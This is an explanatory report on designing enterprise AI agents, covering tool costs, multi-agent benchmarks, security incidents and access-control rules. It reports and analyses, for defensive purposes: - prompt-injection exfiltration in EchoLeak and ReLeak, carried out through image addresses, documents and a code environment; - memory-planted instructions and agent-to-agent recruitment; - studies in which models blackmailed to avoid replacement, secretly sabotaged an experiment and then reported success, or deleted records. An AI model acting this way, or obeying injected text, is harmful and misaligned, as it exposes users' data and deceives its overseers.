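The companies in the previous section kept some agents narrow mainly to limit mistakes with money or confidential data. Developers have also had a technical reason to keep agents small. A model with too many tools costs more to run and more often picks the wrong one, so an assistant connected to everything could do worse work than a set of small agents. Newer software has removed much of this problem, and in several controlled tests a team of agents did no better than one agent with a similar amount of computing.

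### What it costs to connect many tools

Every tool has a description that gives its name, its purpose and the values it needs. In the simplest design, the host puts all the descriptions into the model's context before the employee types anything. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives rough counts of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the tool descriptions for five systems that a software team might connect.

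| System | Tools | Tokens for descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack (chat) | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry (error reports) | 5 | 3,000 |
| Grafana (monitoring) | 5 | 3,000 |
| Splunk (log search) | 2 | 2,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 |

The 58 tool descriptions fill more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window, and adding Jira takes another 17,000 tokens. GitHub has three times as many tools as Slack but needs only about 25% more space, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how much context they use.

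Large companies have far more tools than this. At the payments company PayPal, which has more than 200 MCP servers, the descriptions take up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of the same context, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026).

The host may also have to send the descriptions again at every turn of a conversation. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) estimates the total as

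tokens sent ≈ turns × tools × tokens per tool

Sending 120 tool descriptions of 395 tokens each on every one of 30 turns adds up to about 1.42 million tokens. The context holds only 47,400 of these (120 × 395) at a time, and a provider can charge less for text it has already processed. But cached descriptions still take up space that the model could use for the employee's documents.

Models also confuse similar tools. Anthropic found that the most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong values, especially when tools had similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". An agent that mixes up those two could send a private notice to a whole department. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models with tool lists of different lengths. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time among 10 tools and about 88% among 100, and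 accuracy also fell by about ten percentage points for the other two models. All three were old by 2026, so current models may do better with long lists.

A company can reduce both problems by giving each system to a separate agent. The Splunk agent would then load 2,000 tokens of descriptions instead of 55,000, and it couldn't confuse its two tools with Slack's. This was a good reason to build separate agents when the host had to load every description at the start.

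### Tool search, step by step

With tool search, which Anthropic released for developers in November 2025, the model loads a tool's description only when it needs one. If an employee asks an assistant with the 58 tools above to open a pull request, the model loads only the descriptions it needs for that task.

1. The developer has already given Anthropic's platform all 58 descriptions but marked most of them as deferred, so they stay out of the model's context.
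2. The model starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps three to five tools that it uses often.
3. The model searches for "github".
4. The search software compares this with the names and descriptions of all the tools and returns references to the ones that match.
5. The platform adds the full descriptions of those tools to the context, and the model calls the one that creates pull requests.

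In Anthropic's example, an assistant with more than 50 tools starts work with about 8,700 tokens in its context instead of 77,000. Anthropic reports a reduction of 85%, though these totals work out to about 89%. Other developers have built similar systems, including a gateway described in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) that starts with two general tools, which take up about 170 tokens.

The search adds a delay, and it can fail if a tool's description is vague. When an employee asks for a customer's order history, the search may miss a tool described only as "Execute order query." Anthropic says the search is less useful when an assistant has fewer than ten tools or uses all of them in every session.

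Anthropic also measured accuracy on tasks with large sets of MCP tools.

| Model | All descriptions loaded | With tool search | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | 42% |

Tool search removed a similar share of the errors for both models. But the newer model without tool search beat the older model with it, so improvements in the models were also reducing errors. Anthropic ran these tests internally on a feature it sells, and did not say how many tasks they included. Both models date from 2025, and the size of the benefit could well differ for current ones.

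Developers have also used sub-agents to keep large amounts of data out of the main agent's context. Anthropic offers an alternative for this too, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools. The program can find out who exceeded a travel budget by fetching more than 2,000 expense items for a team of 20, adding them up and returning only the two or three names. This method cut average token use by 37% on complex research tasks.

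With these features, broad access takes up less context but is no safer. An assistant that finds its finance tools through search has the same permission to use them as one that loads them at the start, and an attacker could put text in an email instructing it to search for the payment tool. Tool search also removes a reason developers had to leave out some connectors even if they weren't thinking about security: 20 connectors would have filled most of the context.

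### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several. In the independent team, agents work separately and software joins their answers without checking them. In the centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and reviews the results. In the decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. The hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents message each other directly.

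The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The revised paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table gives average success across models. The last column shows the change relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 40% to 60% would appear as +50%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Change across the four teams |
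|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' research) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (common business tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (system administration and similar work) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −15% to −2% |
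| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −70% to −39% |

The financial tasks are easy to divide among agents. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and may run out of steps before it has looked closely at any of them.

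PlanCraft shows the opposite case. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its limited budget on messages.

Workbench is probably the most relevant of the six benchmarks to an office assistant, and the choice between one agent and a team made little difference there. The team's best result was 3.5 percentage points above the single agent's, a small gain for the extra tokens used. Across all six, a centralised team achieved only about a third as much success per token as one agent.

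#### Whether many tools favour a single agent

Kim and colleagues also report that coordination adds more overhead on tasks with many tools. This finding is weak because each benchmark had a fixed number of tools, so they had only six values to compare, from 2 to 16. Once they allow for this, the effect is no longer statistically significant. On Workbench, the benchmark with 16 tools, the decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent, and they recommend a decentralised team for tasks of this kind. The experiment also can't show what happens with hundreds of tools, where tool search would matter most.

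The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised team. These figures estimate the extra work that results from poor coordination, not the increase in failed tasks. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

#### The 45% rule

Teams of agents help less when a single agent is already good at the task, which the researchers consider their most reliable result. They estimate that adding agents stops helping once one agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Above that level, there are fewer failures left to fix, but the agents still use tokens to coordinate.

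The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although each combination used only 20 tasks and the researchers counted only the best of the four teams. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right, because single agents averaged below 45% on Terminal-Bench and a centralised team still did much worse.

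### Tests that limit computing

A team can outperform a single agent simply because it uses more computing. Three agents that each answer a question once have three chances to get it right, so a fair test should give the single agent as much computing as the team.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the number of reasoning tokens equal on questions that require several linked facts. They also give a mathematical reason to expect one agent to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team send each other. Since the agents write *M* from *C*, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the full context does:

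I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I(*Y*; *C*) measures how much *C* reveals about *Y*. If an agent reads a long contract and reports a 90-day notice period but omits an exception on page 40, the next agent can't recover that exception from the report.

The inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. If a single agent misses the exception because of irrelevant text, a team that divides up the contract may do better. An assistant with 55,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant tool descriptions could have the same problem, which suggests that tool search should help a single agent most where a team would otherwise have an advantage. The argument also assumes that all the information is already in *C*. In an office, agents have to fetch it first, and several agents may be able to read more documents than fit in one context.

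The experiments broadly agreed with the theory. With 500 reasoning tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and a team of agents working in sequence averaged 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the team led 36.4% to 29.0%, but the researchers say that budget is too small to produce useful reasoning in either arrangement. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. However, the agents had no tools, and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

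#### A test with simulated customers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary business work. They ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One model played the customer, who spoke to either a single agent with all the tools or a team of three. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent advised on company policy, and only the third could use the database tools.

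The researchers limited the team to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. The team typically used about three to six times as many as the single agent, so the comparison favored the team. The team still did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44 points.

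Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a team should help in two of these combinations, because the single agent solved only about a third of the tasks. But the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and did so using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used.

The result depends partly on how the researchers built the team. The orchestrator didn't have the descriptions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that didn't exist or gave the wrong values. The database agent carried out orders to change records exactly as written only 25% of the time. The researchers had promised in advance to fix a fault like this and repeat the test, but they acknowledge that they didn't repeat it. In one combination, changing the model that played the customer turned a tie into a ten-point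 gain for the team. The study is therefore good evidence against this team, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

Smaller results suggest that the drawbacks of extra agents aren't limited to customer service. In tests of software that operates microscopes, one-agent and two-agent systems had similar pass rates, but the single agent used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test, according to *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026).

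*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined a method that gives each agent an expert role. Agents described simply as assistants scored 54.41%, slightly higher than the 53.40% scored by agents with expert roles. The paper attributes the method's advantage to extra computing, because the agents were in effect answering the same question several times. A company is therefore unlikely to gain much just by calling one copy of a model its finance expert and another its legal expert.

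### Where more agents did better

Large teams of agents have outperformed single agents on long programming jobs. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of different sizes six hours to reproduce existing software. Averaged over five tasks, one agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 19.31% of the final tests, 32 agents passed 26.52%, and 128 agents passed 28.78%. On one program, a document converter, the score rose from 33.89% with one agent to 55.06% with 1,024.

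Every team had six hours, but a team of 128 agents can do far more computing in that time than one agent can. The larger team's average score was about one and a half times the single agent's. The extra computing could be worth paying for when a company has a deadline and the software divides into parts, but this result is weak evidence for using 128 agents on tasks such as processing expense claims.

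Adding agents can also stop helping fairly soon. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a single agent based on GPT-5-mini solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once in three attempts. A medium-sized team solved 47, but a larger one solved only 39. Each setup solved fewer than half of its successful tasks on all three attempts, so some of the difference between teams may be luck.

### How well agents do office work

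None of these experiments closely resembles a job that crosses several workplace applications, such as finding a complaint in email, checking the customer's contract and issuing a refund. Some benchmarks do test such work. OdysseyBench (2025) has 602 office tasks, which the survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes as crossing applications. Two benchmarks of business software and workplace tasks have more recent scores, but many of their tasks may need only one system.

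*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in nine areas of business software. An agent has to reach the right result and follow the required steps and policies. In October 2026, the 16 systems tested succeeded on between 64.32% and 83.60% of the tasks. Although the tasks cover nine areas, the results don't show that an agent can carry a single job from one area to another.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 852 tasks built from records of real workplace sessions, in which agents read many kinds of files and produced finished work. On a smaller set of 120 tasks that people had checked, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 0.663, the highest of 32 combinations of a model and its supporting software. The researchers haven't released the tasks because they contain confidential company material, so outsiders can't check the scores.

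The two results aren't directly comparable. *EmailBench* (2026), another test of office agents, warns against ranking benchmarks by their headline scores because they measure different things. But even the lowest success rate in CRM-Agent-Bench is well above 45%. Nobody has shown that Kim and colleagues' rule applies to this kind of work, but if it does, adding agents would be unlikely to help.

Agents can score low on long tasks even if they have no trouble moving between applications. If an agent gets each operation right 90% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a five-operation job only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, even when all five operations are in the same program. *OfficePrism* (2026) therefore tests 420 tasks that each stay within one business function, such as finding the head of a department and turning on her out-of-office message. Researchers need such results to measure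 how much harder it is to work across functions.

### Dividing tasks and dividing access

Most of these experiments compare ways of dividing a task. Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same tools so that any difference in the scores would come from how the agents coordinated. An attacker who hijacked one agent in their financial team could have used all the team's tools. The scores therefore don't measure what a company gains in safety, or loses in performance, when it gives each agent different permissions.

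The two kinds of division can occur separately. The table applies them to the five systems from the first section.

| Arrangement | Divides the task? | Divides access? | What a hijacked agent can use directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the grants | No | No | All five systems |
| Five sub-agents with shared credentials | Yes | No | All five systems |
| One agent whose grants change at each step | No | Yes | Only the systems open at that step |
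| Five sub-agents with one grant each | Yes | Yes | One system |

A developer might create the second arrangement thinking it is the fourth. She starts a mail sub-agent, gives it instructions about mail and shows it only the mail tools, but it runs under the same account as the others. Leaving a tool out of the model's context does not necessarily stop the model from calling it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can call an outside tool by its full name without first searching for it. In such a system, hostile text would only need to include the payment tool's name to make the call possible. The host can block that call, but if the sub-agent can also run programs that use the shared credentials, only the finance system's own check can stop it from making a payment.

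In the third arrangement, an agent has access to finance for one step and loses it before opening the mail. This keeps all the information in one context, which Tran and Kiela's argument supports. However, text from an email stays in the context and could still influence the agent if it regains access to finance. To prevent this, a company would have to clear the context before restoring access or keep finance closed for the rest of the task, as the rule in the first section would require.

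Yang and Shi's experiment is the best test here of dividing access, because only the database agent in their team of agents could change records. They found no measurable fall in wrongful changes. But they had designed the database agent to carry out orders without a veto, so a mistaken orchestrator could still cause a wrong change. They outlined a version in which the policy adviser could block an order or a message, but did not test it. Their result concerns honest mistakes, and dividing access might help more or less against an attacker.

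The flaw in their team also suggests a way to divide access with less loss of performance. Yang and Shi later let the orchestrator see the descriptions of the database tools but still didn't let it use them. In a small trial, the share of orders that the database agent carried out exactly as written rose from about 25% to 72% (13 of 18). A company could likewise show a mail agent the format of a payment request without letting it make payments.

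## Security incidents and tests in which an agent's access mattered

Incidents and vulnerabilities in real products are better evidence of how far divided access limits an attacker than Yang and Shi's experiment is. In most known cases, researchers found a flaw and the vendor fixed it before anyone is known to have exploited it. But in one case, thieves used an agent's credentials to steal data from hundreds of companies.

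| Case | What the product could reach | Known harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Copilot, 2025 | The employee's mail and files | None | Microsoft changed its own servers |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customer records at many companies, and a few mailboxes | Large-scale data theft | Vendors cancelled tokens and cut connections |
| ServiceNow's agents, 2025 | Records and outgoing email, through other agents | None, a research finding | Customers can change the settings |
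| Copilot and labelled mail, early 2026 | The employee's sent mail and drafts | Copilot summarised mail it should have left alone | Microsoft corrected its code |
| ChatGPT's containers, 2026 | The conversation and any connected apps | None reported | OpenAI closed the path |
| ReLeak in Copilot, 2026 | Whatever the employee could open | None | Microsoft patched three flaws |

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The AI assistant Copilot could read the employee's mail and any file she was allowed to open. The attacker had no account at the company and couldn't ask Copilot anything.

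An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions phrased as an ordinary business request. When she later asked Copilot about her work, it retrieved the email together with internal documents and followed the instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Her software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. She didn't have to open the email or click on anything, and would have seen only what looked like a broken image. Microsoft had a filter for hostile instructions, another for outside links and a list of approved sites for images, and the attack got past all three.

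The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE rates EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before the researchers published their findings. The company said that nobody had exploited it (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*) and that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data (Windows Central, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*). There is therefore no evidence that EchoLeak affected a customer, but this conclusion relies largely on Microsoft's statements, and a customer would have had trouble noticing such a theft.

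Copilot had no permission to send email in this attack, so an administrator who looked only at its permissions could reasonably have classed it as read-only. But the image gave it a way to send data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which researchers found in February 2024. A hostile email could make Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link, which leaked the data if the employee clicked it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

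Using one agent for mail and another for documents would have reduced the harm from EchoLeak but not prevented it. The hostile email would have reached only the mail agent, so the documents would have been safe, but the attacker could still have taken confidential messages from the mailbox. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping text from outside senders apart from internal material. They write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. An assistant restricted this way may overlook what customers have written.

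### ReLeak and other Copilot flaws in 2026

The researchers who found EchoLeak now work for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 they published ReLeak, three more ways to steal data through Copilot with a single email. They used AI agents to write and test the hostile messages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

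The three attacks each got data out in a different way. In one, Copilot again put the data in the address of an image, which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then fetched. In another, Copilot created a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background software followed the link while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen even after the chat had ended. The third attack used the environment in which Copilot runs code, which had no outgoing network access according to Microsoft's documentation.

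Copilot refused a direct instruction to leak data but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that it also sent data out without asking the employee first. Human approval protects only against steps that the designers recognised as actions, and creating a document probably seemed harmless to them.

The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft released the patches between 17 September and 15 November. Microsoft therefore patched the last flaw 87 to 109 days after learning of it. Cato knew of no affected customers.

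An assistant can become more dangerous without gaining access to more systems. The features for making documents and running code don't require new access to a company's mail or records, but each gave an attacker another way to get data out. Separate agents would help if the agent that runs code couldn't read mail, because a leak in its environment would then expose much less.

Researchers found several similar flaws in 2026. The Next Web reported in June that one, called SearchLeak, could have let an attacker take an employee's emails, calendar entries and indexed files after a single click on a Microsoft link. The problem isn't specific to Microsoft. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in ten days in July. The lack of known victims so far is only limited reassurance, because criminals are developing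 prompt injection tools to use against agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### When Copilot summarised confidential mail

Companies can set a rule that keeps mail with a sensitivity label out of Copilot. In early 2026, an error in Microsoft's code let Copilot's chat read labeled mail in employees' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite this rule, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*. No attacker was involved. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message often includes the incoming messages it replies to.

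The fault came to light on 21 January, and Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. It isn't clear when the fault began. Microsoft said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, which is plausible because Copilot searches with the employee's own rights. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the purpose of the labels, which companies used to keep certain text away from the AI system even when the employee using it was allowed to read that text.

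EchoLeak strengthens the objection. Suppose a finance director has labelled her messages about a planned takeover. If the rule works, a hostile email that hijacks her session can't use Copilot to read their contents. During the fault, it might have been able to read those in her Sent Items folder.

Withholding Copilot's access to the mailbox would have helped, but separating mail from her other systems would not have, because the fault affected only mail. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes an administrator's test with the rule working. Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference to his invented project but couldn't disclose the content. Its search could still find the labelled message, and the company depended on a later check to withhold the content. If Copilot had no permission to open the mailbox, an error in that check would not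 have exposed the message.

### The narrow agent that exposed hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies put it on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connected it to Salesforce so it could use their customer records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those companies' Salesforce systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

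The thieves could query the customer databases directly, without misleading a model, because a token works for whoever holds it. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, first described the theft as affecting Salesforce. Two days later they confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

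Drift had a narrow job, and at a company that connected it only to Salesforce, it didn't link Salesforce to other systems. Replacing a general assistant with agents like Drift would therefore not have prevented the theft. But narrow access did limit the damage. According to Wiz, the thieves opened only a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, all at customers that had connected their mail to Drift Email.

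The theft also shows a drawback of buying many agents from different suppliers, since each supplier may hold tokens that a thief could steal. Suppose a company has ten systems and each supplier independently has a 1% chance each year of losing its tokens.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Systems exposed in each theft | Average systems exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant connected to all ten | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
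| Ten agents from ten suppliers, one system each | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% | Usually 1 | 0.1 |

The average is the same, but the company with ten suppliers would have small thefts more often and would almost never lose everything at once. That is usually better, because a thief with access to both the mail and the payment system can do more than twice the damage of a thief with access to only one. The choice depends on how secure the suppliers are, though. If a small supplier is five times as likely as a large one to lose its tokens, buying ten narrow agents from small suppliers could easily be worse.

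### ServiceNow agents that could recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software for handling requests to company departments such as IT. Its Now Assist product includes agents with different jobs and permissions. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that he could get a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones for a task its owner hadn't intended.

AppOmni reports that Costello could use the other agents to create, read, change and delete records, and to send their contents to outside email addresses. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on at the time. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Costello called what the agents did "expected behavior" under certain default settings, because those settings let agents discover and call each other. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents published by MIT, classes the finding as risk research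 rather than an incident.

Giving each agent separate access did very little to protect the company here. ServiceNow's defaults could move a customer towards the last arrangement in the five-system example, in which every agent can call every other, without anyone choosing it. The weakest agent is then the natural target, because it is likely to read text from many people and administrators are unlikely to watch it closely.

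A company can fix this and still keep its separate agents. AppOmni recommends isolating agents in separate groups by duty, having people supervise the powerful ones, and turning off settings that let agents act unsupervised. An agent that sorts incoming requests might then be able to call one that looks up opening hours, but not one that can email records to outsiders.

### Connected apps, lasting memory and stray passwords

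In the second half of 2026, researchers also published flaws whose harm depended on how many apps the victim had connected. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, and containers for different accounts can't communicate directly. But Check Point Research found that they could all reach the same internal service and read text that other containers had left there. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers used this to send instructions to another person's session and bring data from that person's Gmail back to their own session. OpenAI has blocked this route.

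A user with no connected apps would have risked only what she had told ChatGPT in the conversation. Connecting Gmail would also have put her mail at risk, and connecting GitHub would have put her code at risk. A company could have reduced the harm by giving ChatGPT less access. Separate accounts wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the flaw was in a service the accounts shared.

Varonis, the security company that found SearchLeak, also reported a Copilot flaw called CoSnitch, which was more serious if the user had connected mail, files and calendar. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one part of the attack used a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they survived a password change. After such an attack, a company that withdraws an assistant's permissions also has to clear its memory, or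 the planted instructions will still be there when the permissions are restored. Microsoft has patched CoSnitch.

An agent can also find access that nobody granted it. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file and instead read all of the computer's environment variables, exposing live passwords. The assistant had also repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions, and leaked passwords for production systems and tokens for personnel software. A coding agent officially has no access to personnel records, but this one could read the credentials for them. The report comes from a company that sells security software, but any agent that can run programs could cause the same problem. To keep an agent out of a system, a company also has to keep that system's passwords off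 the machine the agent runs on.

### Models with company mail and a conflict of goals

In 2025 Anthropic tested what AI models with access to company email might do when no attacker was involved. *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave each a harmless business goal, and let them read email and send messages without approval. In some versions the emails showed that the company planned to replace the model, and in others that the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal. In the best-known version, the emails also showed that the person behind the replacement was having an affair.

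According to Anthropic's summary, which Willison quotes, models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. Some blackmailed the person responsible, and some leaked secrets to competitors. The rates varied by model, with blackmail as high as 96% for Claude Opus 4.

The experiments were artificial because the researchers put the threat and the secret in a small set of emails and left few harmless ways to succeed. A real mailbox contains thousands of dull messages, and an agent that reports a conflict may get a reasonable answer. A model might also have recognised the test, or continued the story in the way the planted clues suggested. The 96% therefore doesn't estimate how often a workplace assistant would blackmail anyone. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces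 text in which Anthropic said it knew of no real cases at the time. But the experiments do show that a model whose aims go wrong can do serious harm with just access to private mail and permission to send messages.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Anthropic cautions that good results on this test may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on situations similar to the test, but it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did. Anthropic got broader improvements by training models to explain why an action is right and by training them on documents about the values it wants Claude to have. However, it says its audits can't rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

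#### New scenarios in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment, but its managers decide to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those 19, it secretly altered the work. In one of these cases, it replaced a file so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs, though most of the models sometimes intervened openly.

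Twenty runs are too few to measure a rate accurately. Gemini made covert changes in 11 of 20, so its true rate in this scenario could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. A model that made none could still have a rate of up to 16%. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model.

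Separate access grants wouldn't have prevented this sabotage, because the agent needed to change experiment files to do its job. A check outside the agent would have caught it, such as software that would not start unless the file matched the approved version.

Access mattered more in a scenario about fraud. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder closing his start-up, and could read his files and message his investors. In one run, it sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, and later deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder when he asked. In another run, it discovered the fraud, told the lawyer and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. A company probably doesn't want its agent to decide such matters alone, even if people may well prefer the second result. If GPT-5.5 could only have drafted messages, it couldn't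 have misled or warned the investors.

At least one real incident has occurred since. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer at the software project matplotlib after he rejected its code. The agent was trying to make him reverse the decision. It needed permission to publish the attack but no confidential data.

### The rule against combining three capabilities

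The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from an attacker and has a way to send data out. Willison (2025) applied the term to EchoLeak because Copilot had all three capabilities. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing, because the attacker's text has to instruct the agent to find private data and send it out.

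Meta published a similar principle in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session, unless a person supervises it or there is some other reliable check:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta's rule covers more than data theft. It applies if a forged invoice leads an agent to make a payment, because the agent has read untrusted text, can use a sensitive system and can change something in it. Willison's version doesn't obviously apply, because no secret leaves the company.

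The rule applies to an agent's capabilities, not the number of systems it can access. An assistant with access only to email can break it, because the assistant can read private messages, read messages from strangers, and send replies outside the company. Adding access to finance systems gives an attacker more to steal and a way to take money. A company that wants its assistant to handle suppliers' invoices could follow the rule by removing one of the assistant's capabilities.

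| What the company removes | What the assistant can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Answer questions about the accounts and make payments that staff request | Read suppliers' invoices |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Read invoices and send standard replies | Check an invoice against the order or pay it |
| Changes and outside messages | Read invoices, check them and prepare payments | Pay them or write to the supplier |

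One objection is that a useful assistant needs all three. Handling an invoice means reading, checking and paying it, and an assistant that can do only two of these leaves the third to an employee. The same applies to customer complaints and job applications.

#### Compromises

The most common compromise is human approval, which Meta's rule allows. It works best when people approve only a few unusual actions. Suppose the company gets 200 invoices a month, and 190 of them match an approved order and go to a bank account already on file. Ordinary software can check both facts and let those payments through, leaving ten for a person to examine properly. The hijacked assistant could still ask for a false payment, but it couldn't pay a new account without someone noticing.

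A company can also split the job between a mail agent and a finance agent. This follows the rule if the finance agent accepts only an invoice number and an amount, as in the first section. The split would not protect a company whose agents can pass each other free text, and ServiceNow's customers might be in that position.

Designers also have to find every way data can leave the system, which is difficult. EchoLeak and ReLeak got data out through images, documents and a code environment that was supposed to be closed. A company could therefore believe that its assistant had only two of the three capabilities when it had all of them.

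Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, doubts that restricting access can work as the main defence. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to "Whac-a-Mole", because agents find data that nobody explicitly gave them access to. He advises companies to assume this will happen, detect it and react quickly. The coding assistant that found passwords supports his premise, but his company's products give him a reason to favour monitoring. Detection is also a poor substitute for restricting access when an attack like EchoLeak takes only as long as loading an image. Restricting access also makes monitoring easier. If an invoice agent should only ever open one folder, an attempt to open another is suspicious, but the same attempt would be hard to notice in a general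 assistant that routinely opens unfamiliar files.

The rule gives much less protection against misalignment. An agent that reads only trusted internal mail and can send messages complies, because it has two of the three capabilities. Those two would have been enough for the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments, which needed no hostile text. Companies worried about both problems should also limit which agents can send messages without approval, even if everything those agents read is trustworthy.

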